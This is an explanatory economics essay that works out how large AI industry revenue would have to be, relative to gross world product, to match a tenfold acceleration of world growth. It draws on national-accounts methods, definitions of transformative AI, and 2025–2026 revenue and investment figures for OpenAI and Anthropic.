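# What AI revenue would match a tenfold acceleration of world economic growth

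## The growth definition and the revenue measure

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers who try to forecast it often quantify this as world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. People who follow the AI industry from month to month mostly watch the revenue of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The two measures are hard to compare because one is the growth rate of everything the world produces and the other is the yearly sales of a young industry.

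Estimating the AI revenue that would match a tenfold acceleration of world economic growth requires a growth target, a measure of revenue, and an assumption about how revenue and growth are connected. Defining the target and the measure requires care with national accounts but no theory of growth. Much of the confusion about AI and growth starts with these two definitions.

### Output, revenue and value added

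Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. The World Bank puts GWP at $118 trillion for 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so 1% of GWP is $1.18 trillion. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. For example, GDP includes the full price of a loaf of bread but not the baker's purchase of flour, because the price of the bread already covers it. Statisticians can reach the same total by adding up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms.

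Revenue is sales with nothing subtracted, so adding up AI companies' revenues counts a lot of money more than once, because the companies sell so much to each other. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which draws on estimates by the research group Exponential View, gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool that runs on other companies' AI models. When a customer pays Cursor $100, Cursor pays about $60 of it to Anthropic or OpenAI for the use of their models, and the model company pays about $30 of that to a cloud company for computing. The three companies' revenues add up to about $190. Subtracting what each paid to the next leaves about $40, $30 and $30, which add up to the $100 the customer spent and count the AI revenue only once.

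The AI revenue share, meaning yearly AI sales counted once and divided by GWP, measures the size of the industry, not the share of GWP that AI produced. If a hobbyist spends $100 on AI, that is a final sale and GDP includes all of it. If a bank spends the $100, it is a cost of providing banking services, and GDP includes only the banking services. Much AI revenue comes from business customers like the bank. Anthropic told investors that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies had each brought it at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

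Prices also complicate the comparison. Economists quote "real" growth rates, which exclude price increases. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast real world growth of 3.1% and inflation of 4.7% for the year, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Without the correction for inflation, growth would be roughly 8%. AI companies report revenue in current dollars without this correction, so a company that halves its price and sells twice as much reports the same revenue as before.

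A one-time rise in the level of output is also different from a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose an economy produces 100 and normally grows by 3% a year. A new technology adds 27 to output in its first year, on top of the usual 3, and brings no further increase after that. Output grows by 30% that year, to 130, and then growth returns to 3%. The economy stays permanently about a quarter richer than it would have been, but it does not grow any faster. Its output is 133.9 in the second year and 146 in the fifth, while an economy that kept growing by 30% a year would reach 169 and 371.

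AI revenue is a level, measured in dollars per year, so a high figure does not by itself imply fast growth. Some published figures are totals over several years, rather than levels or growth rates. For example, Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that AI will have a global economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031 (Anthropic thinks this is probably too low). That total equals about a fifth of one year's GWP, but if the count begins in 2026, it averages $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3% of GWP.

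### From a historical comparison to a growth rate

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which needed a name for the kind of AI its grants were about. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. One is the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

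- it can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size;
- it can perform tasks that in 2016 accounted for the majority of full-time jobs in the world, or for over 50% of total world wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people;
- it is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

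Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

Only the wage test involves money, and it uses people's wages to weigh how much human work the AI could do. It can still give a rough idea of scale. Labour income is roughly half of world output, so half of all wages is about a quarter of GWP, or $30 trillion a year in today's economy. An AI industry that did all this work and charged what the workers cost would have sales of about that size. But Karnofsky's test measures what AI systems can do, so a system could pass it on the day of its release with hardly any customers. Competition among sellers could also later push the price of the work far below the old wages.

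Many readers took the comparison with the industrial revolution to mean a smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase people typically use for a much more modest change. He showed the intended size by charting six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the chart, including those from the Black Death, the two world wars, and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, which people usually associate with electricity and computers. On this reading, an AI that mattered as much as electricity would not count as transformative, however much money its makers earned. Muehlhauser did not specify a sum of money or a growth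 rate that would qualify.

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, introduced the growth rate in a 2020 draft report that tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had. She estimated that GWP growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows at 2% to 3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise that to 20% or 30%, enough to more than double the economy in four years. Cotra called this a very extreme standard and said that most economists find even 6% implausible for this century.

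The factor of ten is approximate, because the size of a past acceleration depends on which dates are compared. *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI's effects might build up, includes a table of the world economy's doubling times, based on historical estimates by David Roodman. The doubling time was 539 years in 1500, 223 in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. By these figures, growth sped up less than threefold between 1820 and 1870 and about sixteenfold between 1500 and 1913, so ten is a reasonable round number between the two.

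Cotra also carried over the ratio between growth rates rather than the difference. On her figures, the Industrial Revolution added 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, whereas a tenfold acceleration from 3% would add 27. The historical change took about 150 years, while the definition of transformative AI sets no period. Some evidence supports using the ratio. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that in Roodman's data GWP growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the world economy has been through tenfold accelerations before, and the later one took far less time. The older figures are reconstructions, though, and adding the Industrial Revolution's 0.9 points to today's rate instead would give a target of about 4%.

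Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires a tenfold acceleration of growth, assuming people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Others tend to leave out that assumption when they repeat the definition. With the assumption, an AI can count as transformative before growth has accelerated. Revenue comes only from purchases customers have made, so a comparison with revenue makes more sense if the definition requires growth that actually happens.

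Davidson's own threshold is of that kind. He defines "explosive growth" as growth of GWP above 30% a year, asks whether it could occur by 2100, and concludes that it is plausible but far from certain. In the survey of experts that he discusses, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. (The survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI.)

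*Takeoff speeds report* uses two thresholds for AI's economic impact. The impact is "significant" once AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP, and "transformative" when AI causes something like a tenfold increase in the rate of growth. The $5 trillion is an addition to GDP, so AI companies' sales could be well above or below it. It is also a level, about 4% of today's world GDP, so its effect on growth depends on how quickly AI reaches it. If AI went from adding nothing to adding $5 trillion within a year, world growth in that year would rise from 3% to about 7%. Spread over ten years, the same $5 trillion would add about 0.4 percentage points to each year's growth, which an economist could easily miss among ordinary fluctuations.

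Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal proposed a milder standard in 2025, under which transformative AI would raise the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to three to five times its historical average. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so its growth excludes the effect of adding workers or machines. If TFP had been growing at 1% a year, their threshold would be 3% to 5%. Adding a couple of points for labour and capital gives total growth of perhaps 5% to 7%, which is far below 30%, so two people who agree that AI will be "transformative" can expect quite different economies.

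None of these authors set a threshold for AI revenue. Where they mention money at all, they mean wages or additions to GDP.

### Choosing the growth target

"Ten times faster" could be measured from several starting rates. The table applies the factor of ten to the growth rates that the IMF gave in October 2026, to Davidson's figure for long-run growth per person at the economic frontier (the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes), and to one estimate explained below.

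| Starting rate | Growth now | Ten times that | Years for output to double at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 3.5% | 35% | 2.3 |
| World, 2026 | 3.1% | 31% | 2.6 |
| World, 2026, countries weighted at market exchange rates (estimate) | 2.7% | 27% | 2.9 |
| United States, 2026 | 2.3% | 23% | 3.3 |
| Advanced economies, 2026 | 2.1% | 21% | 3.6 |
| Frontier output per person, since 1900 | 2% | 20% | 3.8 |

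Multiplying the growth rate by ten also multiplies any difference between starting years. Using the 2026 rate instead of the 2025 rate changes the target by four percentage points, more than the world economy's entire growth in 2026. The year 2026 is also an unusual starting point. The IMF assumed that oil prices would rise by nearly 41%, and its economists said that the AI boom was offsetting part of the damage, so the 2026 rate already includes some effect of AI. A long-run rate of about 3% avoids both problems.

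The world growth rate also depends on how countries are weighted. For its headline figure, the IMF weights them by output at purchasing power parity, which values each country's goods at common prices, so a haircut in Delhi counts for as much as one in New York. This gives more weight to poorer countries, which tend to grow faster. The Korea Times gives 2026 growth rates of 3.7% for emerging and developing economies and 2.1% for advanced ones. For those two rates to average 3.1%, emerging and developing economies must have a weight of a little over 60%. At market exchange rates their share is closer to 40%, and the average is about 2.7%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives both versions, but people who quote "world growth" seldom mention which one they are using.

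Whether the target covers the world or only its leading economies matters more than these refinements. If growth in the United States rose tenfold, to 23%, and growth elsewhere stayed the same, world growth would rise by about five points, to around 8%, because the United States produces about a quarter of GWP. World growth would still be far below the 30% mark, even though growth in the United States would be unprecedented. AI could produce this kind of uneven growth, since countries adopt it at very different speeds. The IMF estimates that the United States and China alone account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

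A tenfold acceleration of total output also differs from a tenfold acceleration of output per person. Davidson notes that many economists split GWP growth into growth of output per person at the frontier, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. AI might well speed up the first two, but it is hard to see how it would make population grow ten times faster. Population is growing at a little under 1% a year, so today's 3.1% total growth is about 2.2% per person. If growth per person rose tenfold and population growth stayed the same, total growth would be about 23%. Reaching 31% would require output per person to grow nearly fourteen times as fast as now.

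A single year of fast growth is much easier to reach than several in a row. World growth last passed 5% in 2006, according to *Takeoff speeds report*, and the last five-year period to average more than 5% ended in 1974. The 2006 date holds only if one excludes 2021, when economies were recovering from the pandemic, but the report does propose excluding recoveries from disasters. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, avoids the problem of unusual years by using doubling times. In his version of a gradual takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth averaging about 19% a year.

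The revenue that would match the acceleration is better expressed as a share of output than as a fixed dollar sum, because the dollar amount rises with each year of the boom. From a GWP of $118 trillion, one year of 30% growth would add about $35 trillion of output, compared with $3.5 trillion at 3% growth. The acceleration itself would therefore be worth about $32 trillion, or 27% of GWP. At the start of the tenth year of such growth, the world economy would be more than ten times its current size, and the same 27% would be nearly $340 trillion at constant prices.

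In the simplest version of the target, growth in total GWP rises from about 3% to about 30% a year and stays there for at least several years. This version is the closest to what Cotra and Davidson had in mind, and it is also among the most demanding.

### AI revenue today

Published figures for the size of "the AI market" in 2025 run from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* attributes this fortyfold spread to differences in what each figure covers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures counted what American businesses spent on generative AI, which produces text, code and images, and got $37 billion. Adding up the sales rates that AI vendors disclose gives $100 billion to $135 billion worldwide. IDC put "AI solutions" at $307 billion, and the research firm Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion for all spending on AI. As shares of GWP, these figures run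 from 0.03% to 1.25%. Dubach reasonably considers none of them wrong, but they are not equally useful here. Total spending on AI counts chips and servers twice, once when companies buy them to produce AI and again in the price of the AI they sell, which has to cover that hardware.

The best-documented sales are those of the two largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives their run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In the summer of 2026 these were over $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, together about $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic has since told the American securities regulator that its run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31,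 2026*, 2026). The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, because *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) names no source for its figure of about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months. The two latest figures add up to about $131 billion.

This sum combines revenue counted in two different ways. Many customers buy AI through cloud platforms such as Amazon's. For these sales, as You and Bye point out, OpenAI counts only the part that the platform passes on to it, while Anthropic counts everything the customer paid. Anthropic's revenue therefore looks larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both used the same rule.

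A growing company's run rate is also higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second, according to the Cyprus Mail's account of its prospectus. In the third quarter it was about $17 billion, against OpenAI's $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic took in about $33 billion in those nine months, while its run rate was $81 billion. GWP measures a full year's output, so the strict comparison is with a full year's revenue. Exponential View's count of the generative AI market, which excludes sales between AI companies, gives revenue of $110 billion over the previous twelve months (0.09% of GWP) and a run rate of $175 billion (0.15%). The run rate is the better guide to the industry's current size, provided that sales do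 not fall. Growth has become less steady lately. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter and then, if the November figure is right, stopped rising.

The $175 billion figure dates from June 2026, and You and Bye write that the whole market was approaching $200 billion by late August. Updating the total to November requires a guess about the rest of the market. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had added about $26 billion to their combined run rate, an increase of a quarter. The total is around $225 billion if the rest of the market did not grow, and $250 billion if it grew at the same rate. Both are about 0.2% of GWP, or $236 billion, which is a fair working figure for the AI revenue share at the end of 2026. You and Bye call the market "around one-thousandth the size of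 the world economy", which is closer to the two companies' $105 billion than to the whole market's revenue. They also calculate, "very naively", that revenue tripling every year would match the present world economy in about six years.

The share is smaller at purchasing power parity, because world output measured that way is somewhat more than $200 trillion, and $236 billion is a little over 0.1% of that. But this fraction mixes two kinds of dollars. World output is valued at common prices, which marks up what poorer countries produce, while AI revenue is the money companies received, at market exchange rates. To make the two consistent, we would need a breakdown of AI sales by country so that sales in India or Brazil could be marked up in the same way. Purchasing power parity suits comparisons of how much people in different countries produce and consume, but for the AI revenue share, market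 exchange rates put revenue and output in the same money.

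## Counting only what the AI industry itself produces

The simplest way to connect AI revenue with world growth is to treat AI as one industry among many and count only its own output. When an industry produces more, GWP rises by the extra production, even if the product makes nobody else more productive. Firms and people who use AI may also gain, and leaving out these additional gains makes the required AI revenue share higher.

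### The share an industry needs

World growth is the average of all industries' growth rates, weighted by their size. An industry's contribution is its share of output at the start of the year multiplied by its growth during the year. For example, an industry that makes up 10% of GWP and grows by 20% contributes 2 percentage points to world growth.

Statistical agencies apply the same rule to real growth. The formula in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *How to Calculate Contributions to Percent Change in real GDP* multiplies each component's share of the previous period's GDP by the growth of its volume, which excludes price changes. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives an example from the end of 2003, when American GDP grew at a rate of 3.6% and consumer spending contributed 2.2 percentage points. If consumer spending had stayed flat and everything else had been the same, GDP would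 have grown at a rate of 1.4%.

To apply the rule to AI, divide the world economy into the AI industry and everything else. Let *s* be AI's share of GWP at the start of the year, let *a* be the growth of AI output in percent, and suppose that the rest of the economy grows by 3%. Then

GWP growth = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × 3

and for GWP to grow by 30%, the AI share has to be

*s* = 27 / (*a* − 3)

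The 27 is the percentage-point increase in growth from 3% to 30%, and *a* − 3 is the gap between AI's growth rate and that of everything else. If AI output doubles during the year, *a* is 100 and the required share is 27/97, or 28%.

| AI growth in the year | AI share of GWP at the start | In dollars, at today's GWP | AI share of GWP at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | $68 trillion | 66% |
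| 100% | 28% | $33 trillion | 43% |
| 200% | 14% | $16 trillion | 32% |
| 900% | 3% | $3.6 trillion | 23% |

The AI industry now makes up about 0.2% of GWP. To produce 30% world growth from there, it would have to grow about 136-fold in one year, from $236 billion to $32 trillion, which would bring it to 21% of GWP. The final share cannot be lower than that, however small the industry is at the start. If everything outside AI made up the whole of a world economy of 100, it would grow only to 103, and AI would have to supply the other 27 of the 130.

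Strictly, *s* is a share of value added. AI revenue counted once is a little larger because AI and cloud companies buy electricity and other supplies from outside the industry. The difference seems small. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimated that the American AI industry produced about $274 billion of AI services and model training in 2025 and spent about $12 billion on power.

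The growth rates in the table refer to the volume of AI output. The last column assumes that AI prices keep pace with other prices, which is a bigger problem because AI of a given quality gets cheaper very quickly. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance fell by about 94% a year. With that adjustment and a similar one for training, the industry's output grew by about 2,600% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 145% in money terms.

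If *a* is 2,600, an AI share of only about 1% seems to be enough for 30% growth. But the quality adjustment is based on benchmark tests, and a customer whose AI scores far better on a benchmark does not necessarily get 27 times as much value from it. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this. As an upper bound, they calculate that the quality gains would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if those gains had passed fully into final output.

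Their inflation-adjusted total is also easy to misread. In 2023 prices, the AI industry's output for 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about as much as US GDP, although its value in 2025 was about $250 billion after subtracting power and labour. BEA warns against using inflation-adjusted levels to judge the relative importance of products whose relative prices have changed a lot, such as computers. Revenue growth, corrected for general inflation, is safer to use in the formula because it values AI at what customers pay for it. At 145% growth, the required share is 19%.

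### From one fast year to several

The target is 30% growth for several years, and AI's share of GWP rises each year. In the 200% case, AI starts at 14% of GWP and ends the first year at 32%. A larger industry can contribute the same 27 points with slower growth, so AI needs to grow by only about 88% in the second year, which takes its share to 46%. In the third year it needs to grow by 62%, which takes its share to 57%. By then its sales have risen from $16 trillion to about $148 trillion a year at constant prices.

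After ten years of this, AI would make up about 92% of the world economy. AI's growth rate would then be close to the world economy's 30%, because the rest of the economy would be too small to change the average much.

World growth is 30% in each of these years, while the AI share at the start of the year rises from 14% to 32% to 46%. The same AI share is also compatible with different rates of world growth. With AI at 14% of GWP, world growth is 3% if AI grows no faster than the rest of the economy, about 9% if AI grows by 50%, and 30% if it grows by 200%. These cases cannot be told apart from a single year's revenue. A constant AI share is even less informative, because it only means that AI revenue and GWP are growing at the same rate, which could be 3% or 30%.

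Korinek and McKelvey point out that the semiconductor industry's quality-adjusted output grew enormously for decades while its share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable, because each generation of chips was so much cheaper for the same performance.

Fast revenue growth can also take years to have much effect on world growth. You and Bye's naive extrapolation had AI revenue tripling every year. If it did so from today's 0.2% of GWP, and other output grew by 3% a year, world growth would be 3.4% in the first year, 4.1% in the second and 6.3% in the third. By then AI companies would be selling about $6.4 trillion a year, 27 times as much as now, and world growth would be very good, though nothing like an industrial revolution. Growth would reach 12% in the fourth year and 28% in the fifth.

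Most of the acceleration would come in the last two years, so the result depends heavily on whether AI revenue can still triple once it is 5% or 10% of the world economy. If the industry took ten years to reach 10% of the world economy, world growth would average only about 4.1%, even though AI companies would by then be selling more than $17 trillion a year.

### When AI replaces other output

All these calculations assume that AI's growth does not reduce output in the rest of the economy. Suppose a bank pays $100 for AI and cancels a $100 subscription to some other software. The AI industry's value added rises by $100, the software company's falls by $100, and GDP does not change. If the AI replaces $100 worth of staff time instead, the bank's own value added, which includes wages, falls by $100. GDP rises only if the bank produces more than before, or if the people and equipment it no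 longer needs produce something elsewhere.

The part of new AI revenue that replaces other output is called displacement. If a fraction *d* of new revenue is displacement, the required share becomes

*s* = 27 / ((1 − *d*) × *a* − 3)

If AI grows by 200% and half of its new revenue replaces other output, the required share rises from 14% to 28%. The one-half figure is only an illustration, and a severe one. In a world economy of 100, AI would grow from about 28 to 83.5. The rest would have grown from 72 to about 74, but AI replaces 28 of that, leaving about 46. In a single year, total output would rise by 30% while output outside AI would fall by more than a third. By comparison, American output fell by roughly a quarter over four years during the Great Depression.

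At the same 200% growth, if more than about two-thirds of new AI revenue replaced other output, no starting share would be large enough for a tenfold acceleration, because there would be too little other output left to replace. If all new AI revenue replaced other output, AI could grow to half of the world economy without raising growth above 3%.

The amount of displacement depends partly on how AI sales divide between final users and businesses. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy note in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that exports and computing for research also count as final sales. They knew of no data on the split, but assumed that a large share of sales went to final users because few other firms had adopted AI yet.

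That assumption looks weak for 2026. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from large companies, and bank data suggest that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, according to Knightley in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* Final purchases can also replace other output, since a household that pays $20 a month for a chatbot may spend $20 less on something else.

Displacement may also be temporary. A clerk replaced by AI may be unemployed for a year and then find a job in a hospital, and the rest of the economy then recovers what it lost. Displacement could therefore be much smaller over ten years than in the first year, particularly if new jobs are easy to find. If half of the new revenue still displaced other output throughout the decade in which AI rose to 10% of GWP, world growth would average about 3.5%, only slightly more than the 3% expected without AI.

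### Data centres and current growth

AI companies' revenue does not include what they and their suppliers spend on building data centres. When a cloud company buys servers, GDP counts the purchase as investment before the servers have produced any AI for sale. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, note that AI already affects American GDP through this investment boom, while economists are still debating its effect on productivity.

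Investment is currently much larger than sales. The five largest American technology companies may spend as much as $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, or about three times the AI industry's annual sales. Carpinelli and colleagues expected the two to be similar. They calculated that a rack of AI servers costing about $4.5 million to install would rent for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it would pay for itself in about a year. They used quoted rental prices and assumed the servers would always be rented, but large customers negotiate their own contracts, and companies keep many servers for training their own models.

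Estimates of how much of American growth comes from this investment range from nearly all of it to almost nothing. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without information-processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown at a rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) estimates that AI investment contributed 1.3%, at an annual rate, in the same period. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had "basically zero" effect on American growth in 2025, according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*.

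Most of this disagreement is about imports. GDP covers only domestic production, so statisticians add the price of an imported server to investment and then subtract it as an import. In an example Rubinton gave ColoradoBiz, an American store buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, and American GDP mostly records the $500 difference. Servers are counted the same way, and most of what goes into an AI server comes from abroad.

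Researchers also disagree about which purchases to include. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, objects that information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. He prefers to count computers and software, although these still include ordinary office computers. Epoch AI handles that problem by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributing only the spending above it to AI.

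*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, applies the growth identity to categories of spending instead of industries. It takes software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, multiplies each category's share of GDP in the previous quarter by its real growth, and then corrects for trade in computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the resulting figures. The table compares them with other estimates that also correct for imports. Except in the last row, figures are in percentage points of annualised growth.

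| Period | Estimate | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Over 1 | 0.3 |
| Second and third quarters of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Not given | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Second quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

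The corrected figures for 2025 average about 0.3 points, close to the estimate of the analyst Joseph Politano, who attributed 0.2 points of the year's 2.2% growth to AI investment, according to Tom's Hardware. Hatzius's "basically zero" is therefore closer to the corrected figures for 2025 than Furman's calculation, which did not subtract imports. The contribution has been larger in 2026. In the first quarter it was 0.73 points, about a third of the 2.1% total growth, and Knightley arrives at the same fraction for the year. These numbers are still provisional. With earlier data, the Fed economists' method gave 0.63 points out of 1.6% growth, according to Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*.

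The import correction can mislead readers into thinking that AI investment lowers GDP. Subtracting imports only cancels equipment that statisticians had already added as investment or as stocks in warehouses. Buying a foreign server therefore leaves American GDP roughly unchanged, and the work of building and wiring the data centre around it raises GDP. For example, the American economy grew at a rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* ("Imports of AI equipment lowered US GDP growth in the third quarter") cites an estimate by analysts at Euler that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth, and concludes from it that AI investment is holding the economy back.

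GWP includes the full value of a server that the United States imports, because the server counts as production in Taiwan or Mexico. Carpinelli and colleagues cite forecasts of $300 billion to $350 billion for the large technology companies' AI investment in 2025. If that is comparable with the $700 billion for 2026, the increase is about 0.3% of GWP. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, because the prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. AI sales increased by less, with OpenAI and Anthropic together adding about $100 billion to their run rates between January and November, or less than 0.1% of GWP. Investment and the two companies' sales together added perhaps 0.4 percentage points to world growth, before any displacement,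 out of the 27 that a tenfold acceleration needs.

AI spending probably displaces some other investment. American business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, up to the first quarter of 2026, and Knightley thinks that technology spending "cannibalised" it. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports a similar finding by an analyst at Pantheon. Data centres can displace other projects by taking the construction workers and chips they need, according to the National Memo's commentary. AI may not have caused the whole decline, since chip-factory construction also fell after a government subsidy programme ended. But to the extent that AI did cause it, even the corrected figures in the table are too high.

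None of this is yet a productivity effect, which would mean that workers produce more per hour because they use AI. Building a data centre raises GDP just as building a hotel does, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. Soto and colleagues compared American industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity seems to grow faster in the most exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so there is little sign that AI has changed them. The effect may come later, and it is hard to measure. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, warns that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count the huge investment, and understate its wider effect on productivity.

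Investment also contributes to growth only while it is rising. If the technology companies spent $700 billion again in 2027, at unchanged prices, they would build as much as in 2026, but that spending's contribution to world growth would fall from about 0.3 percentage points to zero.

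## Adding the gains to those who use AI

A company that pays $100 for AI usually expects to gain more than $100 from it. If it does gain more, and the gain is higher production, GWP rises by more than AI revenue does, so a tenfold acceleration requires less AI revenue. Economists and forecasters estimate this effect either by multiplying the increase in AI revenue by an assumed gain per dollar or by applying Hulten's theorem, which starts from how quickly AI becomes more productive.

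### The value multiplier

The value multiplier is the amount added to GDP for each dollar of AI revenue. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, assumed a multiplier of 10 when he estimated in 2025 how soon AI might add 20% to American GDP. That would be about $6 trillion a year, so AI companies would need about $600 billion of American revenue. Greenblatt put their worldwide revenue for 2025 at roughly $20 billion, guessed that half of it was American, and noted that revenue had been tripling every year. At that pace, growing from $10 billion to $600 billion takes a little under four years, so he arrived at a date in the first half of 2029.

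Most of the increase comes in the last year, when revenue would go from $200 billion to $600 billion. With a multiplier of 10, the extra $400 billion would mean $4 trillion more output. This is about 13% of American GDP, though Greenblatt put growth in that year at roughly 10%. Either rate would be well short of a tenfold acceleration, even though AI would by then have added a fifth to GDP.

Greenblatt was not very confident in the extrapolation. He gave about a 35% chance that revenue would grow at least this fast until it reached $600 billion before 2030, and thought a multiplier of 3 or 5 was also defensible. So far, revenue has grown faster than he assumed. His path implies a run rate of about $100 billion at the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $131 billion by November.

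To apply the method to the world, suppose that GWP would grow by 3% without any new AI revenue, so that AI has to add another 27% of starting GWP. If *m* is the multiplier and *a* is the growth of AI revenue in percent, AI revenue at the start of the year has to be

*s* = 27 / (*m* × *a*)

as a share of GWP. The table gives the results if AI revenue triples during the year, so that *a* is 200. Both shares are percentages of GWP at the start of the year.

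| Value multiplier | AI revenue at the start | AI revenue at the end | Revenue at the end, at today's GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35% | 4% | $4.8 trillion |
| 5 | 2.7% | 8% | $9.6 trillion |
| 3 | 4.5% | 13.5% | $16 trillion |
| 1 | 13.5% | 40% | $48 trillion |

With a multiplier of 1, the starting share is almost the same as when AI is one industry among many. A multiplier of 10 cuts the share to a tenth of that.

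These shares are for one year of 30% growth, and they rise if the boom continues. With a multiplier of 10, AI revenue has to increase by 2.7% of GWP every year. Eventually it grows at 30%, like the rest of the economy, and settles at 9% of GWP. With a multiplier of 3, it settles at 30% of GWP.

The multiplier affects the date less than the share. Suppose that AI revenue triples every year from today's 0.2% of GWP. With a multiplier of 10, world growth would be about 7% in the first year, 14% in the second and a little over 30% in the third. With a multiplier of 1, meaning that users gain nothing beyond what they pay for, growth would be close to 30% in the fifth year. So a tenfold difference in the multiplier changes the date by only about two years, as long as revenue keeps tripling.

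### Evidence for the multiplier

Support for a high multiplier usually starts with William Nordhaus, who estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. The 2.2% refers to profits above the normal return on investment, so total gains were about $45 for each dollar of these extra profits. Gains per dollar of revenue were smaller, because companies spend most of their revenue on costs. If extra profits were 10% of AI revenue, Nordhaus's ratio would imply gains of about 4.5 times revenue. For a multiplier of 10, they would have to be 22% of revenue. Anthropic was still reporting losses when it filed to sell shares, so it is too early to apply the ratio to AI with any confidence.

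Consumer surveys give a high ratio more directly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. Consumer surplus is the most people would pay for something minus what they actually pay. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year, so the surplus was about 14 times revenue.

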